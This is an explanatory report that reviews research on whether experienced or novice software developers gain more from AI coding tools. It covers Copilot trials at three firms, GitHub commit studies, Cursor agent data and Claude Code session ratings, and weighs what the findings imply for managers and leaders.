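# Do experienced developers gain more from AI coding tools than novices, and what does the answer say about managers and leaders?

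## How software work is organised, and what the studies compare

AI coding tools write and edit software code using the same kind of large language model that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2022, economists and software researchers have tried to measure how much more developers produce with these tools, and they disagree about whether novices or experienced developers gain more. Software suits this kind of research because developers' work is recorded in detail. GitHub, the largest site where open-source developers store code and work on it together, records all activity on its system, according to MIT IDE's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025). Researchers can therefore count what thousands of developers did before and after they started using a tool.

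A developer using one of the newer AI coding tools describes a task, hands it over and checks the result, much as a manager does with an employee. Some writers therefore treat studies of these tools as evidence that skill at directing others has become more valuable. Others point to how much one person can now finish alone, and conclude that firms need fewer managers. The computer scientist Peter Naur had already compared programming to managing in 1985, when he described the programmer as a "manager of the activity in which the computer is a part". *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026), a study of software engineers, opens with that line. Whether research on programmers can support a conclusion about managers depends on which part of the work the researchers measured and whom they called experienced.

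### From issue to release

Suppose customers of an invoicing program ask for a button that exports their invoices to a spreadsheet. An engineering manager, who has formal authority over a team of developers, decides that the team will build it this month. Someone records the request as an issue, which is an entry in a shared list that describes the task and holds the discussion about it. A senior developer decides how the export should work, because the choice affects parts of the program that newer colleagues have never seen. The manager or the senior developer then assigns the issue to a junior developer.

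A junior developer works on a branch, a separate line of the code where her changes don't affect anyone else. Each time she finishes a coherent piece, she saves it as a commit, a labelled change that the team can later undo. When her change works, she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits into the main version. Automatic tests run on it. Another developer, often a more senior one, then reads the code, asks for corrections and approves it, and someone with permission merges it. In an open-source project, where anyone may read the code and propose changes, that person is a maintainer. Maintainers are often volunteers, and they have little authority over contributors beyond the right to refuse their code. Finally, a senior developer or maintainer bundles many merged changes into a release, a published version with a number and a list of what has changed.

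Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, treat this sequence as a hierarchy of six levels, each built from the one below: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, whole projects and releases. Studies measure work at different levels. Demirer, Musolff and Yang start from weekly commits and follow the work up to releases, while Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, rely mainly on pull requests.

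Neither unit has a fixed size. Before the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, developers at Microsoft completed about 0.9 pull requests a week and developers at the consulting firm Accenture about 0.13. Accenture's developers open fewer because each pull request changes a client's live system and has to pass several rounds of checking, so the gap does not measure how fast they work. Many researchers use other measures, such as time per task or developers' own opinion of their productivity. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different indicators across 45 papers on coding assistants, with a typical paper using about five.

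Much of the work between issue and release is coordination: assigning tasks, passing on information, resolving dependencies between people, and reviewing and merging their work. Managers do only some of it. Cui and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 36% of Microsoft developers reviewed code several times a day, and most people who review code have no one reporting to them. A tool could therefore greatly change the amount of coordination in a project without changing any manager's job, or change managers' jobs while leaving the amount of coordination much the same.

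### Three kinds of tool

An autocomplete tool suggests the next lines of code while the developer types. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion and still does everything that follows, from the commit to the release. GitHub Copilot, the first such tool to be widely used, went on general sale in June 2022. Cui and colleagues tested the early version available in 2022 and 2023.

An interactive agent writes and edits code step by step while a developer directs it. One example is Claude Code, which is made by the AI company Anthropic and runs on the developer's own machine. The developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the existing code, changes several files, runs the tests and revises its work if they fail. The developer can watch, interrupt and approve as the agent works. These tools began to spread in early 2025.

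The developer does not watch an autonomous agent as it works. GitHub introduced one in May 2025 under the Copilot name. A developer assigns it an issue as she would to a colleague, and it works on a remote computer until it has a draft pull request ready for her to review. In the invoicing example, such an agent does the junior developer's work from the assignment to the pull request, which people then review. Demirer and colleagues point out that the line between the two kinds of agent has blurred, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way depending on the task.

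These tools have improved quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR put it at up to 27 hours for publicly available models, on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Even the more recent studies lag behind these improvements. The developers whom Demirer and colleagues followed had all adopted their agents by the end of 2025, and the autocomplete trials tested a much older kind of tool.

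### What counts as experienced

The most obvious measure of experience is years of programming. Feng and colleagues called engineers senior if they had at least five years of full-time work and at least one year in an advanced post, and junior if they had at most one year of full-time work. They excluded everyone in between. GitHub data doesn't show whole careers, so *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used the number of years a person had been active on the site. This measure would class someone who had programmed at a bank for two decades as a newcomer if they had only recently joined GitHub.

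Cui and colleagues used Microsoft's personnel records to divide developers by time at the firm and, separately, by rank. They split time at the firm at the median, which was between two and four years (Microsoft would not let them publish the exact figure). They also divided developers by the number of pull requests each had completed before the trial. Demirer and colleagues use past output too, sorting developers into four groups by weekly commits. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an early analysis of Copilot users, defines "less experienced" developers as those with below-median activity. Output is an odd substitute for experience because, as Cui and colleagues note, senior managers write less code. A low count may therefore belong to a beginner or to a veteran who spends the week in meetings and reviews.

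An experienced programmer can also be new to a particular program. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) describes an earlier METR study that took account of this by having experienced open-source developers work on repositories (the stored code of a project) they already knew. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) makes a related distinction between core developers, who are mainly responsible for a project, and peripheral developers, who contribute occasionally.

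Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures users' expertise in the particular task. The researchers had Claude, the company's model, read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depends on how precisely the user gives directions, what the user asks Claude to verify, and who tends to correct whom. Job titles do not affect it, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust rates as a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce rates as an expert. The weakness is that the ratings rely on a model's reading of conversations, without any direct test of the users.

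The same developer can count as experienced by some of these measures and as a novice by others. Suppose Ines has written banking software in Java for fifteen years, and a payments company hires her at a senior rank to work on a system written in Rust. She is experienced by years of programming and by rank. She is a novice by time at the firm, by the number of pull requests she made there in the previous quarter, and by knowledge of the codebase. Her rated expertise can change within a morning, from low when she asks how Rust manages memory to high when she explains how a refund must settle across two currencies. If an AI tool doubles her output, one study will record a large gain for an experienced developer and another a large gain for a novice, and both will be accurate. It helps to reserve "experience" for years of programming, "seniority" for rank in the firm and "expertise" for command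 of the task.

Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment at an IT services firm based in India, with 6,806 employees in the randomised group. Before the day, participants took a timed coding test and tests of reasoning and working memory. They also reported their years of work, the share of their week spent on similar coding, and their knowledge of AI. The researchers can therefore test which of these six measures is associated with a larger benefit from AI when the other five are held constant.

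### What managers do

Software records show coordination better than any other part of a manager's job, but managers also answer hard questions that their staff cannot settle. In a well-known model of the firm that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, less knowledgeable workers deal with routine problems and pass the exceptions up to people who know more. Managers also set direction, which in the invoicing example meant deciding that the export button was worth a month of the team's time. They evaluate people as well as code, and their evaluations affect pay and promotion. They also hire people and develop their skills, though senior developers share much of the teaching. Feng and colleagues treat code review as one of the main occasions for teaching, because a reviewer who explains an objection passes on judgement that isn't found in manuals.

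Managing and leading overlap but differ. Managing means organising people and resources to get agreed work done, and it usually relies on the authority of a position. Leading means getting people to take up a direction, which a person can do without any authority. The maintainer of a popular open-source project may lead hundreds of contributors without managing any of them. An engineering manager may spend years running an orderly team that works towards goals someone else chose.

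For the argument about AI, the distinction between managerial skill and a managerial role matters more. Managerial skill is the ability to set goals, delegate, judge work and develop people, whereas a managerial role is a paid post with authority over others. Anthropic's researchers suggest that "management skills" may transfer to directing an agent, but this implies nothing about how many managers a company should employ. If every developer spends the day delegating to agents, the skill becomes useful to more people, even though a company whose teams have shrunk may need fewer managers. Only part of the skill applies to agents, because directing one requires setting clear goals and spotting faults, but not recruiting staff, resolving conflicts between colleagues or persuading people to stay.

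### How the studies make their comparisons

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should not differ in any other way that matters. The largest of the trials with a fixed control group that Cui and colleagues analysed took place at Microsoft. About half of the 1,746 developers in that trial got access to Copilot in September 2022, and the rest had to wait. Many of those with access never tried it, so the researchers estimate the effect of use by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in the share of people using the tool. For example, if the group with access produces 5% more, and half of it uses the tool while nobody in the other group does, the estimated gain per user is 10%.

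Without a trial, researchers can compare developers who adopt an AI tool with similar developers who don't, before and after the adoption date. Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a developer whose past activity was similar, but use the match's data from exactly one year earlier, because someone who appears to be a non-adopter today may be using AI privately. The method assumes that both developers' activity would have changed in the same way without the tool, which is false if people adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Daniotti and colleagues use a variant that compares each developer's own output across quarters.

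*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares open-source developers just above and just below the eligibility threshold for a Copilot access programme. The two groups should be nearly alike, much as in a randomised trial, so a sudden difference between them at the threshold probably comes from the tool. The estimate applies only to developers near the threshold and may not hold for beginners far below it.

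## The case that less experienced developers gain more

An experienced developer already knows most of what an autocomplete tool can suggest. A junior developer building an invoice export may not know which library writes spreadsheet files, what date format it requires, or the usual way to loop through a customer's invoices. Without help, she searches online, tries something and corrects it. Her senior colleague has written such exports before and only needs to type the code. If a tool suggests the right code to both, she might save an hour and her colleague a few minutes, which narrows the gap between them.

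Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, give a more general reason to expect less experienced developers to gain more. Older software could only follow rules that programmers had spelled out, so it took over routine tasks and raised the value of people with skills such as analysis and programming. A language model learns from examples of finished work, so it can pick up habits that skilled people follow but cannot explain. On this view, AI tools can substitute for experience by passing those habits on to people who have not yet acquired them.

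### The first Copilot experiment

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested Copilot just before it went on general sale. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers through Upwork to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on how quickly the code passed twelve automatic tests. Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without, a saving of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

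Less experienced programmers seemed to benefit more. Each extra year of programming was associated with about eight fewer minutes saved. The p-value, which is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if experience made no difference, was 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Copilot also saved more time for people who programmed for more hours a day, and for those aged 25 to 44 compared with younger participants, and both of these patterns had p-values below 0.05. Few of the freelancers were beginners. The job advertisement asked for experienced JavaScript engineers, and participants averaged six years' experience. Peng and colleagues suggested that such tools could help people move into software careers if later studies found the same pattern.

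### Trials at three firms

Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work rather than a set exercise, using trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot. At Microsoft and Accenture, a control group waited months for access. The manufacturer invited all its teams in random order within about six weeks. After excluding some people, such as those who had left, changed organisation or did not develop software, the researchers had weekly data on 4,867 developers.

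| Firm | Developers | Trial period | Rise in pull requests among users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | September 2022 to April 2023 | 27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 316 | July to December 2023 | 17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed manufacturer | 3,030 | September to October 2023 | 54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | 4,867 | | 26.1% | 10.3 |

A standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. The true effect is probably within about two standard errors of the estimate, here between 6% and 46%. The combined figure averages the firms' estimates, weighting each by one divided by the square of its standard error, so more precise estimates count for more. Microsoft gets about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer only 6%, although the manufacturer supplied most of the developers.

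The estimates are noisy partly because developers' output varies so much from week to week. At Microsoft, the standard deviation before the trial was 1.49 pull requests a week, well above the average of about 0.9. Developers there completed none in 63% of their weeks in the data, and those at Accenture completed none in 87%.

The trials also left little time when only one group used Copilot. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails in February 2023 raised the figure to 42.5%, but in April the company opened Copilot to everyone because developers in the control group were asking for it. Cui and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the weeks when Copilot use differed most between the groups. Without this weighting, the combined estimate falls to 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

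Accenture abandoned an earlier trial in April 2023 after layoffs that included 42% of the participants, and Microsoft did not keep full records of who used Copilot. Among the 204 developers who remained, Cui and colleagues estimate a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%. The abstract of the 2026 version in *Management Science* keeps the 26% figure but adds that "results vary across experiments".

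The 26% estimate applies only to developers who took up Copilot because the trial gave them access. People who respond to an invitation may be those with the most to gain, and Cui and colleagues give the example of junior developers who still read all their email. But people who respond may also be those who write little code and therefore gain less. Merely offering the tool had a much smaller effect. At Microsoft and Accenture together, developers with access completed 4.7% more pull requests, with a standard error of 3.6. Cui and colleagues say that developers have since adopted these tools quickly, so the effect on users may now be the better guide for managers.

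### Who gained at Microsoft

Only the Microsoft data allow a comparison of newer and more established developers. By the end of the data period, 81.6% of developers with short tenure (time at the firm) had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of those with long tenure. The gap by rank was smaller, with 79.2% of junior developers and 74.4% of senior developers having tried it. Both differences are statistically significant. Short-tenure developers were also more likely to keep using the tool after the first month.

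The pattern is less clear when developers are grouped by earlier output. Those who had completed few pull requests before the trial adopted Copilot sooner, but by the end adoption was slightly higher in the more productive group. The less productive group accepted a larger share of the tool's suggestions, 25.9% against 24.2%.

The effects on output are in the same direction in every comparison. In the table below, a build is a run that turns the code into a working program.

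| Microsoft developers compared | Pull requests | Commits | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tenure and long tenure | +39% and +13% (p = 0.21) | +27% and +8% (p = 0.28) | +35% and +9% (p = 0.26) |
| Junior and senior rank | +40% and +7% (p = 0.13) | +21% and +16% (p = 0.77) | +29% and +13% (p = 0.47) |
| Low and high earlier output | +33% and +24% (p = 0.65) | +28% and +14% (p = 0.38) | +30% and +18% (p = 0.55) |

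None of the nine differences is close to statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Their agreement is weaker support than nine independent results would be, because all nine describe the same developers, and someone who opens more pull requests will usually make more commits and builds too. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, told Walsh in an interview for *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers* that "we actually don't see much of an effect" for the more experienced developers. That fairly describes the estimates, but their margins of error are so wide that they are also compatible with a substantial gain.

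Cui and colleagues also divided the developers into quarters, which gives even less precise results. When they were grouped by tenure, the newest quarter completed 59% more pull requests and the longest-serving quarter completed 5% fewer, as the theory predicts. But when they were grouped by earlier output, the lowest quarter gained 15% and the next quarter gained 53%. If Copilot mainly made up for missing skill, the lowest quarter should have gained the most. This result counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, because low output does not always mean low skill.

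Two other calculations in the paper show much larger differences. Without the extra weight on the weeks of greatest contrast, pull requests rose 31% among short-tenure users and fell 18% among long-tenure users. Comparing developers only by whether they had been offered Copilot gives a 15% rise for the short-tenure group and a 5% fall for the long-tenure group. Either gap would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

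These results are harder to interpret than they look from their p-values. Cui and colleagues warn that comparing the effect of being offered Copilot across groups mixes differences in how many developers took it up with differences in how much it helped them. New hires also tend to speed up as they settle in, with or without AI. The paper's main equation assumes that all developers share the same week-to-week trend. If the separate calculations for newcomers and veterans make the same assumption, they will count some of the newcomers' ordinary progress as a benefit of Copilot and any slowdown among veterans as a harm.

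### The parallel from customer support

Customer support allows a cleaner comparison, because agents with different amounts of experience do the same job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 agents at a business-software company as it introduced an assistant that suggests replies during chats. Problems solved per hour rose by 15% on average and by 36% among the least skilled fifth. They did not change significantly among the most skilled fifth, whose resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. The assistant's makers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers, so newcomers were receiving the best agents' questions and phrasing. Agents who had been there two months and used the assistant did as well as agents who had been there more than six months and worked without it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar pattern at the Chinese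 company Alibaba, where the lowest-rated agents improved most and customer ratings fell for the top fifth.

The time saved was also largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom practised but which appeared often enough in the training data for the tool to learn from. This fits the idea that the tool supplies knowledge a person lacks.

The parallel with programming is imperfect. GitHub trained Copilot on public code rather than on the work of each firm's best developers. It can supply common patterns, but not a team's reasons for building its program in a particular way. Senior developers also do different work from junior developers, so a smaller gain among them could reflect their tasks as much as their knowledge.

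### Limits of the evidence

*Generative AI and labour productivity*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, provides some support from outside Microsoft. It studied programmers at the Chinese company Ant Group, which introduced its own coding model, CodeFuse, in September 2023. Code output rose by more than 50% among users, but the gain was statistically significant only for entry-level and junior staff. The researchers compared users with similar colleagues on teams that had not been told about the model, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. Finding a significant gain only among junior staff also does not prove that they gained more than senior staff.

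Another weakness of both Copilot studies is that researchers from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took part in them. The firms also ran the three trials for business reasons, and nobody registered an analysis plan beforehand, so the choice of groups to compare was not fixed. However, random assignment protects the overall estimate from many other sources of bias, and the researchers did report the unfavourable Accenture trial.

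Part of the tenure gap may arise because long-tenure developers were more likely to stop using Copilot. The estimates count anyone who tried the tool as a user from then on, even if they soon stopped, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may therefore understate Copilot's effect on those who keep using it. This does not explain the gap by rank, because junior and senior developers were about equally likely to continue.

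Counting pull requests may also miss some of what senior developers gain. A senior developer who finishes her coding early may spend the time on design or on helping colleagues, and neither adds to her count. The time that senior colleagues spend reviewing juniors' extra pull requests is also not deducted from the juniors' gains.

The counts also don't measure the quality of the extra code. Cui and colleagues could not read the code, so they relied on indirect signs. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, and the share of successful builds barely changed for either short- or long-tenure developers. At Accenture, the share of successful builds fell by 17%. The researchers found no evidence of worse code at Microsoft, but the approval figures combine all ranks, so they don't show whether reviewers were as happy with the juniors' additional work.

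A junior developer can also produce more without becoming more skilled. In interviews with 18 practitioners for *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues, 2026), several senior engineers feared that juniors would come to depend on tools whose output they could not check. The customer-support study provides limited evidence that people can learn from an AI assistant. During outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months still finished chats faster than they had before its introduction. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, though, and handling a chat is a much narrower skill than judging whether a change will damage a large program.

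All the Copilot evidence here concerns autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trials at the three firms, note that most published estimates come from chatbots and early tools like autocomplete. Their data also cover agents and still show larger percentage gains among less active developers, who are not necessarily less experienced.

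## The case that experienced developers gain more

AI agents write working code for anyone who can describe what they want, so the ability to write code separates developers less than it did. The result depends more on knowing what to ask for, how to divide the work and how to tell when the output is wrong. On this view, that judgement comes from experience, so experienced developers benefit more from AI.

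In the invoicing example, a junior developer asks an agent for a button that exports invoices to a spreadsheet, and within minutes she has one that works on her test data. Her senior colleague asks for the same button, but he also tells the agent to leave out cancelled invoices, reuse the program's existing date format and prepare large exports in the background, because one customer has 200,000 invoices. He then checks whether one customer can download another's invoices. The agent wrote his version as fast as hers, but only his is ready for release.

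Who gains more depends on where novices lose time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent cuts the time for writing code to almost nothing but doesn't change the time for specifying and checking. If a junior developer used to spend six hours writing and two specifying and checking, and her experienced colleague spent two hours on each, both now need about two hours, so she works four times as fast as before and he works twice as fast. If she instead spent four hours on each, and he spent three hours writing and one specifying and checking, she now needs about four hours and he needs about one, so she works twice as fast and he works four times as fast. The argument that experienced developers gain more therefore depends on novices losing most of their time deciding what to build and finding out whether it works, while the argument that novices gain more depends on their losing it writing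 code.

### What agents leave to the developer

Developers who use agents seem to keep the deciding and checking for themselves. According to *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), early adopters in 2025 defined the requirements, set out a design for the agent to work from and evaluated the result. The agent may have done more of the work, but the developers held themselves fully accountable for it. By 2026 agents were much more involved in these steps, but the basic division of roles had not changed.

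Splitting work into smaller tasks appears to help developers who use coding agents. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers tackling 33 issues with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers who split an issue into smaller tasks were more successful than those who handed it over whole, according to the summary in *Agentic Much?* (2026). The main obstacle was that the agent lacked knowledge of the project, and results improved when developers supplied it. This favours people who know the codebase, who are not always those with the longest careers.

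Knowledge of the codebase also helps a developer notice faults that don't stop a program from running. One respondent in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) complained that an agent "often wrote custom code for pre-existing functions in core libraries". Such code can pass every test, and a developer who doesn't know the libraries has no reason to suspect the duplication.

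In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people about how they check AI-written code. The respondents were divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals, and all did some "vibe coding", which means describing a program in words and judging it mainly by running it. The groups had similar opinions of the code's quality but handled its faults differently. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging the code themselves, and they reported more confusion when something broke. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never checked it were non-developers.

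However, novices and professionals did not differ significantly on debugging or confusion. The clear difference was between professionals and people with no programming background, which is weak support for the idea that long experience matters. The answers are also self-reported. Half of the professionals had been vibe coding for more than a year, so some of their advantage may come from practice with AI.

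Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, found a sign of that kind of advantage when participants added a feature to a Java web application in late 2024. The median time was 30.7% lower for those using an AI assistant, and the estimated gain was 55.9% for people who already used AI habitually. This part of the study was observational, so habitual users may have differed from the others in other ways.

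### Open-source developers before and after AI

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of evidence that experienced developers gain more, covering 160,097 GitHub users in six countries. Their comparison by experience appears in the version *Science* published in January 2026, but not in the first preprint.

GitHub doesn't record which code AI wrote, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python. They started with functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had certainly written, mostly in 2018, before capable AI models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a different model wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned from these pairs of human and AI functions that did the same job. When given a human-written function and an AI-written one that it hasn't seen before, it rates the AI-written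 one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

The researchers then ran the classifier on 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States. The newest American GitHub users relied on it most, for 37% of their code, compared with 27% among the longest-standing users.

To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer with themselves in other quarters. In simplified form, their model is:

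commits in a quarter = developer's usual level + effect of that quarter + β × AI share of the developer's code + error

The developer's usual level accounts for lasting differences between people, such as talent or free time. The quarter effect accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as a slump in the software industry. The coefficient β then measures whether a developer makes more commits in quarters when AI writes more of their code.

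Experienced developers do gain more on average. Daniotti and colleagues found that going from no AI use to 29% is associated with 3.6% more commits overall. Among developers they classify as senior, based on years on GitHub, the same change is associated with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers show no statistically significant effect. Experienced developers who used more AI also tried more new combinations of software libraries, which the researchers take as a sign that these developers were moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming. Newcomers showed no such change.

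These results are associations, because nobody assigned developers their level of AI use. A new project full of routine code could raise both a developer's AI use and their commits. Adjusting for quarters also does not account for changes in newcomers' activity as they settle in or lose interest. As with the Ant Group study, a significant effect in only one group does not prove that the effects differ between groups.

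The classifier's mistakes probably make the estimates too low. Misjudging how much AI developers used makes the link between AI use and output look weaker than it is, and the estimated effects grow substantially when the researchers correct for this. The classifier has less code to analyze for a newcomer who writes only a few functions in a quarter, so noisier measurement could partly explain why newcomers show no gain.

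Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. In support, they cite Hoffmann and colleagues' evidence that developers with access to Copilot spent more time coding and less on coordination. But that shift could raise a senior developer's commits even if she were no better than a junior at finding errors. Daniotti and colleagues did not observe anyone reviewing code, and they leave the effect on quality to future research.

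The timing also fits the theory poorly. If experienced developers gain more because AI has taken over writing the code, their advantage should be clearest with interactive agents. Daniotti and colleagues found the advantage in data that end in 2024, before agents became common, when most developers were using autocomplete and chatbots. The same generation of tools seemed to favour newer developers at Microsoft.

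### What Cursor users accept

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor's coding agent, released in November 2024, using data from 1,000 organisations. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not, before and after the agent became the default way to generate code. Weekly merges rose by 39% relative to the comparison group, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly over the next six months. The share of bug fixes fell, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025).

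The comparison group had only eight organisations, so unusual months at one or two of them could have shifted the estimate. The 39% also describes whole organisations, so it doesn't show which developers' output rose. The evidence on experience comes instead from how often developers accepted the agent's code.

Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation in Sarkar's data) had a 6% higher acceptance rate with agents. The difference remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, by contrast, less experienced workers accepted more suggestions. This fits the theory that autocomplete is most useful to someone who does not know what comes next, whereas using an agent requires specifying a whole task.

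How people used the agent also suggests that experienced developers gain more. For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask for an explanation of code. People who planned first also had higher acceptance rates. These differences are small, and people may plan first on the kinds of task where agents do well anyway. Still, they are consistent with Sarkar's suggestion, quoted by LeadDev, that agents may shift programming towards "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

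However, acceptance is a poor measure of productivity. A developer may accept code because it is good, because the task was easy, or because she has not looked closely. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted agents' code 14% more often than engineers did, but designers are probably not better judges of code. They may have asked for simpler things or noticed fewer faults.

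The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much time each change saved. If a novice accepts 50 of 100 changes that would each have taken her three hours to write, the agent saves her 150 hours of writing. If a veteran accepts 53 of 100 changes that would each have taken him one hour, it saves him 53 hours, despite his higher acceptance rate.

Acceptance by someone else is a better test of quality. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) examined 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 developers made with agents on GitHub. The less experienced developers' pull requests contained more than twice as many commits as those of the more experienced group, but their acceptance rate was 31% lower. They also attracted 4.52 times as many review comments and stayed open 5.16 times as long. Counting all the code produced would therefore favour the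 less experienced group, but counting only the code that others were willing to use might not. Maintainers may have been just as wary of inexperienced contributors before agents existed. The figures show that experience still matters, but without a comparison from that period, they can't show whether agents have made it matter more.

Sarkar's later work with Cursor followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, as models improved. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi's post on Cursor's own site, reports that messages about architecture grew by 52% and those about code review by 51%, compared with 15% for the design of screens and buttons. Complex requests grew about three times as fast as simple ones. Developers seem to have given more of their attention to work that calls for judgement, but the post does not separate them by experience. Messages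 about learning also grew by 50%, so some users may have been asking the agent for knowledge they lacked.

### Expertise in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's study of Claude Code measured expertise rather than experience, and success rather than acceptance. It covered sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated the users, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, and attributed each decision to the user or to itself. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

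More expert users got more work from each instruction. In a typical novice session, each prompt led Claude to take about five actions, such as reading a file or running a test, and to produce about 600 words, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work and the users. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, the researchers found that each step up the five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. From the bottom of the scale to the top, that compounds to about 41% more actions, whereas the number of actions more than doubles without the adjustment.

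A long chain of actions is useful only if it succeeds. The study's strictest measure, verified success, requires Claude to judge that the user achieved the goal and to find firm evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
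| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These rates compare sessions matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject, and whether the user had a software occupation. Experts were especially good at recovering sessions that had run into errors or failed tests, turning 15% of them into verified successes, compared with 4% for novices.

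Verified success rises by at most 18 percentage points across the whole scale, and at least 13 of those points come by the intermediate level. Most of the benefit seems to come from a working grasp of the task, with mastery adding only a little. This weakens the study as evidence that veterans gain far more than competent colleagues with a few years' experience.

A programming career made even less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. They reached at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88%. The ten largest occupations were all within seven points of software staff, and managers did slightly better than software staff. The study supports the idea that judgement makes agents more useful, but much of that judgement is about the problem to be solved, and people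 can acquire it outside software.

The success rates also can't show who gained most, because the study has no sessions without AI for comparison. Suppose novices would have completed 1% of these tasks without Claude, and experts 25%. Claude would then have added 14 percentage points for novices and only 8 for experts, even though experts still succeeded more than twice as often.

Another weakness of the ratings is that Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of expertise was who corrected whom. Even a knowledgeable user may look confused when a session goes badly, which would strengthen the apparent link between expertise and success. Experts may also be more likely to run tests and save commits, and so leave more of the evidence that verified success requires. That would not explain the gap in partial success, which does not depend on such evidence. Anthropic's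 researchers checked some of the classifications against automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating or changing code. But they could not tell whether anyone later used the code. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that people outside software can use it successfully.

The researchers say that if the returns to expertise begin to fall, that would suggest models are starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Over the seven months they studied, success rates rose both inside and outside software occupations, and the gap between the two groups did not change.

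### Experiments that compare skill levels

Google tested the effect of seniority directly in the summer of 2024, before agents were common. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of its engineers the same realistic C++ task. Half, chosen at random, could use three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adjusted pasted code to its surroundings, and one that edited code in response to written requests. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for differences between the developers, the researchers estimated a time saving of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about 40% to a loss of about 3%.

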